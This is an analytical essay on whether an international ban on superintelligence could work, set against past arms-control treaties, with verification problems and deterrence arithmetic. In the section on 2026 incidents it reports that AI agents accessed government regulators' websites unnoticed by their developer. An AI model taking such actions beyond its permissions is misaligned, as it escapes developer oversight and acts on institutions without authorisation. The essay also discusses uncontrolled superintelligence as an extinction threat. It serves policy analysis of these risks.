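| As far as anyone knows, no country that signed has seriously broken it | 2 |
| Nobody anywhere did the forbidden thing afterwards | 0 |

Only the Baruch Plan fails the first rule. The test bans of 1963 and 1996 are the only ones that pass the third. The 1996 ban fails the second because it has never come into force, and both test bans fail the last because countries that refused to sign went on testing.

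Even these numbers depend on judgement and on the choice of cases. Italy's overweight cruiser is counted as a serious breach of the naval treaty, and Russia's late production of CFCs as a serious breach of the Montreal Protocol. A more lenient judgement would raise the successes under the third rule from two to four. Adding the ban on blinding lasers would probably give the last rule one success out of eleven, its first.

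## How a superintelligence ban compares with the precedents

A success rate gives every past attempt equal weight, although some resembled a halt to superintelligence far more than others. The table compares each major ban with the halt in MIRI's draft agreement on five questions.

| Ban | What the parties gave up | Who had to agree | Could anyone see cheating? | What happened to cheats | Cheating it could survive |
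|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Weapons that many officials thought of little use | Any state with laboratories | Hardly | Almost nothing | A huge secret programme |
| Chemical weapons | Ageing stocks | Eight states with declared stocks, then the rest | At declared sites | Air strikes on Syria, and the loss of its vote | Occasional attacks |
| Nuclear tests | Some new warhead designs | The nuclear states | Yes, above roughly a kiloton | Sanctions on North Korea, which never signed | Very small tests |
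| Spread of nuclear weapons | A bomb that few members had tried to build | The two superpowers, then nearly everyone | At declared sites, less well elsewhere | Sanctions, and sometimes bombing | A few new nuclear states |
| Battleships, 1922 | Ships that strained budgets | Five navies | Their number, but not always their size | Nothing | Somewhat oversized ships |
| Long-range and intermediate-range missiles | Mostly surplus weapons | Two governments | Yes, by satellite and later by inspection | Complaints, then American withdrawal from one treaty | A few dozen hidden missiles |
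| Ozone-depleting chemicals | A product with replacements in sight | The main users, then everyone | Yes, but years late | Export limits and aid for Russia, and raids by China's own government | Years of illegal production |
| Cloned and edited babies | Little so far | Each country separately | Only when someone talked | Prison for He Jiankui | Isolated births |
| Superintelligence | Much better general-purpose AI | The United States and China, then every country able to build it | Large data centres, but hardly any small clusters or research | Loss of chips, then sanctions, then force | None, if MIRI is right |

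A halt would require its members to give up more than any of the earlier bans did, and it could survive less cheating. It compares better on the other questions, since two governments could start it, as two governments did with the missile treaties, and a large data centre is much easier to find than a germ-weapons laboratory. Most critics have focused on the comparison with nuclear weapons, but many of their objections also apply to comparisons with the other bans.

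### Companies profit from AI

Governments build nuclear weapons only by deliberate choice, and few powerful companies lose money when treaties restrict them. Private companies build most AI. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, count 51 notable machine-learning models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen* adds that an AI treaty would restrict a technology people use for programming and drug discovery, so a pause would do more harm the more widely AI was used. A ban would therefore face opposition inside each country as well as from its rivals. According to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*, Donald Trump told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" rules but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

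Some critics say AI resembles illegal drugs more than weapons because the profits are so large that someone will always supply it, just as smugglers get drugs even into prisons. Supporters of a treaty reply that a ban would remove much of the profit, since anyone who built a forbidden system would have to hide it. Drug dealers can sell in secret because each sale is small and private, but a company could not secretly serve millions of customers. This reply is weaker for a company that kept a forbidden model to itself and sold only what the model helped it make, such as new medicines. Supporters also concede that a government might want a secret system for military advantage, or might build a safe one and find that nobody wanted to punish it.

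Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, rejects the nuclear comparison in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. He writes that a nuclear bomb does one thing, whereas AI is closer to industrialisation. The Industrial Revolution also produced terrible weapons, such as poison gas and bombers, and free societies responded by restricting particular weapons and uses while leaving factories in private hands. He wants the same approach to AI, with bans on government surveillance and on destructive acts such as cyberattacks. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) likewise recommends bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

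These proposals assume that a person or a government decides what an AI system does. A law against cyberattacks can punish whoever orders one, but it can't restrain a superintelligence that nobody controls, which is the danger a halt is meant to prevent. Patel expects many competing companies to have similar AI, and he says he would worry more about private control if one of them could take over the world. By MIRI's reasoning, having many competing developers would increase the danger, because any one of them could make the fatal mistake.

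Patel also fears that governments would abuse their power over AI. He argues that terms such as "catastrophic risk" are so vague that an administration could use them against a model that criticised its tariffs. A cap on training computation is harder to abuse in this way because it is a number. MIRI's proposed ban on some AI research would be easier to abuse, since officials would have to judge which papers bring superintelligence closer.

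### Great powers would have to stop first

The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the strongest states keep their nuclear weapons, while a halt to superintelligence would bind them first. Supporters of a halt answer that even a government hoping to cheat would want its rivals to comply, and that all governments want to survive. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that no country has an interest in AI that could wipe out humanity. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China.

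Whether restraint is rational depends partly on what each government believes about the danger. Trump's administration does not talk as if it shared Miotti's view. It now calls all artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI. In November 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said of the SI race, "We must stay ahead." Frudd reports that Trump said "whoever wins SI wins". A leader who thinks one country can win will see a halt as giving up the chance to win. If Chinese leaders think the same, each side will suspect the other of continuing in secret.

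### Where to draw the line

An AI company, unlike a nuclear weapons program, could cross a dangerous threshold by accident, because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. Klyman and Piliero point out that a country can run a power reactor without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so inspectors know which steps to watch for. Peaceful and dangerous AI can't be separated this way, because a system that helps chemists find medicines might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

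According to an article in AI Frontiers, even a crude, outdated nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the military value of AI rises gradually with its performance, as happened with engines and electricity. The article accepts that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting lead, but calls the concept ambiguous and unproven.

The line between civilian and military nuclear work is less sharp than these critics suggest. France extracts plutonium from spent fuel for use in power stations, and Iran enriched uranium to 60% while calling its programme peaceful. Negotiators can agree on a line without knowing exactly where the danger begins. The 150-kiloton cap on nuclear tests did not mark any natural boundary, yet both superpowers roughly kept to it. A FLOP cap could work the same way if governments set it low enough.

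Better training methods would weaken a FLOP cap every year. A definition based on ability would not go out of date this way, but inspectors would struggle to apply it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would permanently ban AI that exceeds the human brain in most functions or could threaten humanity. Computers have long outperformed people at particular tasks, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that regulators would have to decide when progress across many abilities had gone too far.

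### Chips as the uranium of AI

AI Frontiers argues that AI has no ingredient like enriched uranium or plutonium that governments can withhold. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of them to China, and Chinese companies may learn to make their own. Klyman and Piliero are more hopeful because they see computing power as one part of AI that governments can control, and they say the United States and China hold more than two-thirds of the world's supply. But they add that very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly.

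Recent events give some support to both views. Bessent said in November that China was buying few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it built up its own industry, which suggests that export controls encourage substitutes. He also thought China was probably "many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The objection matters less for a halt that China had joined, because the halt would require counting chips rather than keeping them from China, and inspectors could then visit Chinese chip factories too.

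### Data centres hold other secrets

International inspectors can visit a civil reactor without learning much about the country's army, but a data centre may hold military intelligence, company secrets and private records. To be sure that the United States was not training a forbidden model, China might want to inspect the NSA's data centre in Utah, which the American government would be very unlikely to allow. An army could also hide a data centre in a bunker with its own power supply, so inspectors would want to search military bases as well as declared data centres.

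Supporters have proposed several ways to verify a ban without exposing secrets. A neutral international body could carry out inspections, so that neither rival's spies would enter the other's buildings. Cryptographic methods might one day prove that a group of chips was not training a large model, without revealing what the chips were doing. Scher and colleagues would first check whether chips were training a new model or running an existing one. New START inspectors counted warheads under covers, which is a partial precedent for checking one fact while hiding others, although a warhead count is much simpler to check.

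AI Frontiers also published an argument that a slowdown need not wait for new technology, because the United States and China could give auditors broad access to their major AI companies. That seems feasible for a company's main training projects if its government orders it to cooperate, but it would not cover military sites. The two governments could exempt a few of those sites, but any exemption would have to be small, since even 1,000 H100 chips could soon exceed MIRI's cap. So the objection about secrets is still the hardest for supporters to answer in practical terms.

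### When the limit is zero

Cheating becomes more rewarding as a limit gets stricter, as Coe and Vaynman argue about nuclear weapons, and a halt to superintelligence would set the limit at zero. Extra nuclear weapons also lose value once a country has enough to destroy its enemy, whereas AI, according to Klyman and Piliero, is unique in offering advantages that do not level off.

A simpler calculation than theirs shows how a larger reward raises the amount of checking a treaty needs. Suppose that a cheat gains G if it succeeds and loses L if others catch it in time, and that p is the chance of their catching it. On average, cheating brings it

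(1 − p) × G − p × L

This is negative, so cheating doesn't pay, when

p > G / (G + L)

If the loss stays at 100, the required chance of detection rises quickly with the gain.

| Gain from successful cheating | Loss if others catch the cheat | Chance of detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | More than 9% |
| 100 | 100 | More than 50% |
| 900 | 100 | More than 90% |
| 9,900 | 100 | More than 99% |

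A treaty with larger penalties needs less checking. If the loss in the third row also rose to 900, a detection chance just above 50% would be enough. But no other country could easily impose so large a loss on the United States or China. Detection also has to come before the cheating country builds a superintelligence, because it may be impossible to punish after that.

A government's gain from cheating depends on how dangerous it thinks superintelligence is. Suppose it values winning the race at 1,000 and counts a disaster as a loss of 1,000. If it sees a 10% chance of disaster, its average gain from an undetected project is 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 1,000, or 800. If it would lose 100 by being caught, a treaty would still need an 89% chance of detection to deter it. If it sees a 50% chance of disaster, it gains nothing on average, so no deterrent is needed. A 10% chance would have the same effect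 if the government thought disaster nine times as bad as winning was good. Persuading leaders of the danger could therefore do as much for a halt as better inspections, though it would have to work on every leader whose country could build a superintelligence.

### Thirty years without a failure

The nuclear record also shows how demanding a target of zero is over time. By the usual count, four countries have joined the five recognised nuclear states since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Four in 56 years is about 0.07 a year. If failures come independently and at a steady rate, the chance of having none in t years is

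e^(−0.07 × t)

where e is about 2.718. Over 30 years the exponent is −2.1, which gives a chance of about 12%.

| Length of the halt | Chance of no failure at the nuclear rate |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 50% |
| 20 years | 25% |
| 30 years | 12% |
| 50 years | 3% |

A halt would need a failure rate of about 0.0035 a year, one-twentieth of the nuclear rate, to have a 90% chance of lasting 30 years without a failure. Replacing Israel, whose first bomb came before the treaty, with South Africa still leaves four nuclear failures.

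There are good reasons to think the nuclear rate overstates the risk that a halt would fail. Great powers sometimes tolerated new nuclear states to protect other interests, as the United States did with Israel and Pakistan, but they might not tolerate a breach of a halt if they thought one superintelligence would kill everyone. The nuclear rate has also not been steady, since no country has become a nuclear state since North Korea's first test in 2006. Finally, a developer that exceeded the FLOP cap might still be years away from a superintelligence, which would give others time to act.

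Other differences suggest that a halt could fail more often. The nuclear powers enforced a rule that let them keep their own weapons, whereas the countries enforcing a halt would be the most likely to cheat. Companies might break the rules as well as governments. Training is also getting cheaper, while plutonium is still hard to make. The 12% figure therefore can't be used as a forecast, but it shows that a halt would have to do far better than the nuclear regime, which many people consider a success.

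### Rivals who fought a common enemy

MIRI thinks no past treaty is a satisfactory analogy for a halt, partly because none fully shows whether a halt would last for decades. It prefers the comparison with a wartime coalition.

Several of its examples involve bitter enemies. Greek cities, including Athens and Sparta, suspended their wars with one another to fight Persia in 481 BC. Chinese Nationalists and Communists paused their civil war to resist Japan in the 1930s. American and Iranian forces fought on the same side against the Islamic State in Iraq after 2014.

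Coalitions also spend heavily, and MIRI cites this against the objection that a halt would cost too much. At its wartime peak, the United States spent more than 40% of its annual output on the Second World War. MIRI expects a halt to cost far less, even though countries would give up many of AI's potential benefits. Coalition members also plan for what comes afterwards. The Allies designed a new international financial system at Bretton Woods in 1944, while they were still fighting, and members of a halt would use the time to work out how to build AI safely.

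The comparison helps explain why MIRI does not rely on deterrence. MIRI imagines that either the United States or China becomes fairly sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other has serious doubts about going ahead. Some companies and smaller states would still want to race, and threats might not stop people who expected unlimited wealth or power. The coalition would therefore have to make superintelligence impossible to build, by controlling chips and banning research. A cheater would then have to hide years of research as well as a training run.

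MIRI answers the objection that superintelligence is not an external threat by inviting readers to think of a "country of geniuses in a data center" as a hostile foreign power. But the companies building that data centre would be American or Chinese, so each government would have to act against some of its own richest citizens, whereas the Greeks did not have to close their most profitable businesses to resist Persia.

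The incentives also differ. A country that abandons an alliance in wartime often exposes itself to the enemy, but a government that secretly left a halt might expect to win everything, unless it was already convinced that superintelligence would destroy it. The comparison with wartime alliances therefore assumes that governments already hold the belief a halt most depends on, that superintelligence would destroy them.

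MIRI's examples are more useful for explaining why rivals might agree to a halt than how they could keep one going for decades. The seven coalitions lasted between two and ten years, and rivalry usually returned once the common enemy was beaten. China went back to civil war, the Western allies and the Soviet Union began the Cold War, and the United States has since bombed Iran. A successful halt would also keep the threat that held it together out of sight, because no superintelligence would be built.

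### Crises that led to agreements

Klyman and Piliero write that governments controlled nuclear weapons in response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and they hope AI will not need a similar catastrophe. But the bombings alone may not have been enough. The Baruch Plan failed within a few years of them, and it took 18 years and another crisis to produce the first treaty banning most kinds of nuclear test.

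That crisis began in October 1962, when an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and for 13 days the superpowers were close to war. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the missiles after Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. The two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct communications link and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August.

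| Event | Agreement that followed | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Gas warfare, 1915–18 | Geneva Protocol, 1925 | About 7 years after the war |
| Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 18 years |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Limited Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | 10 months |
| Report of the ozone hole, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 28 months |
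| Discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme, 1991 | Additional Protocol, 1997 | 6 years |
| Sarin attack at Ghouta, August 2013 | Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention | A few weeks |

The fastest responses built on existing work. American, Soviet and British negotiators had been discussing a test ban since 1958, governments had adopted the Vienna Convention on ozone two months before the ozone hole was reported, and Syria joined a treaty that already existed. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that a plan should be ready before leaders decide to act. However, the table includes only crises that led to action, so it omits cases like the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk in 1979, which brought no new inspections.

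### What governments did after the AI incidents of 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets (Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*). This happened in the middle of the year, and the company did not notice at first. The incident is evidence that a leading company can lose track of the systems it already has. It is weaker evidence on whether a superintelligence would kill people, and it caused nothing like the fear of the Cuban crisis. The ozone hole was a closer match, since it was also discovered after the fact, but its discovery directly measured the damage that scientists had warned about.

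Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that month to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the channel was not yet working in mid-November. Klyman and Piliero had suggested something similar in 2024, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required the American and Soviet navies to give notice of dangerous manoeuvres. They also wanted governments to announce large training runs, which would be more useful for a halt than incident warnings.

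Governments would also have little to report through the channel. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, reports that no American federal law requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous abilities. The main American testing centre has a yearly budget of $15 million, while its British counterpart has nearly $90 million. China's government has more power over its companies but divides the work among several agencies, some of which lack technical skill. The United States and China would need to know much more about what companies were doing at home before they could verify a halt in each other's territory.

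On 29 September the heads of large AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards. Görgen points out that no public authority can receive reports or punish a company. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force is working on how companies might report incidents, but it is not a regulator.

The leaders reached an understanding at their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents, so keeping the promise in a war could put China at a disadvantage. Until the two sides define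 which decisions the promise covers, neither can tell whether the other is keeping it. The promise limits only how armies use AI, so companies remain free to build more capable systems.

Competition continued alongside these talks. On 16 November the American government further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. At about the same time, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting their AI supply chains. In Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said it needed watching. He has opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of it.

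In Congress, Sanders and Casar went further than the president. Their bill, introduced in September, would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). The government could break up companies that violated it, and executives could go to prison for decades. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Amodei's milder outline of 30 November would let the government block unsafe models and might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026)). Casar replied that AI too powerful for humans to control should be banned outright.

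Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If they moved as fast as Kennedy and Khrushchev did after the Cuban missile crisis, they could have an agreement by mid-2027. But the 1963 negotiators had already spent five years on the terms of a test ban, while the 2026 AI talks covered sharing warnings and ways to test systems, but not a halt.
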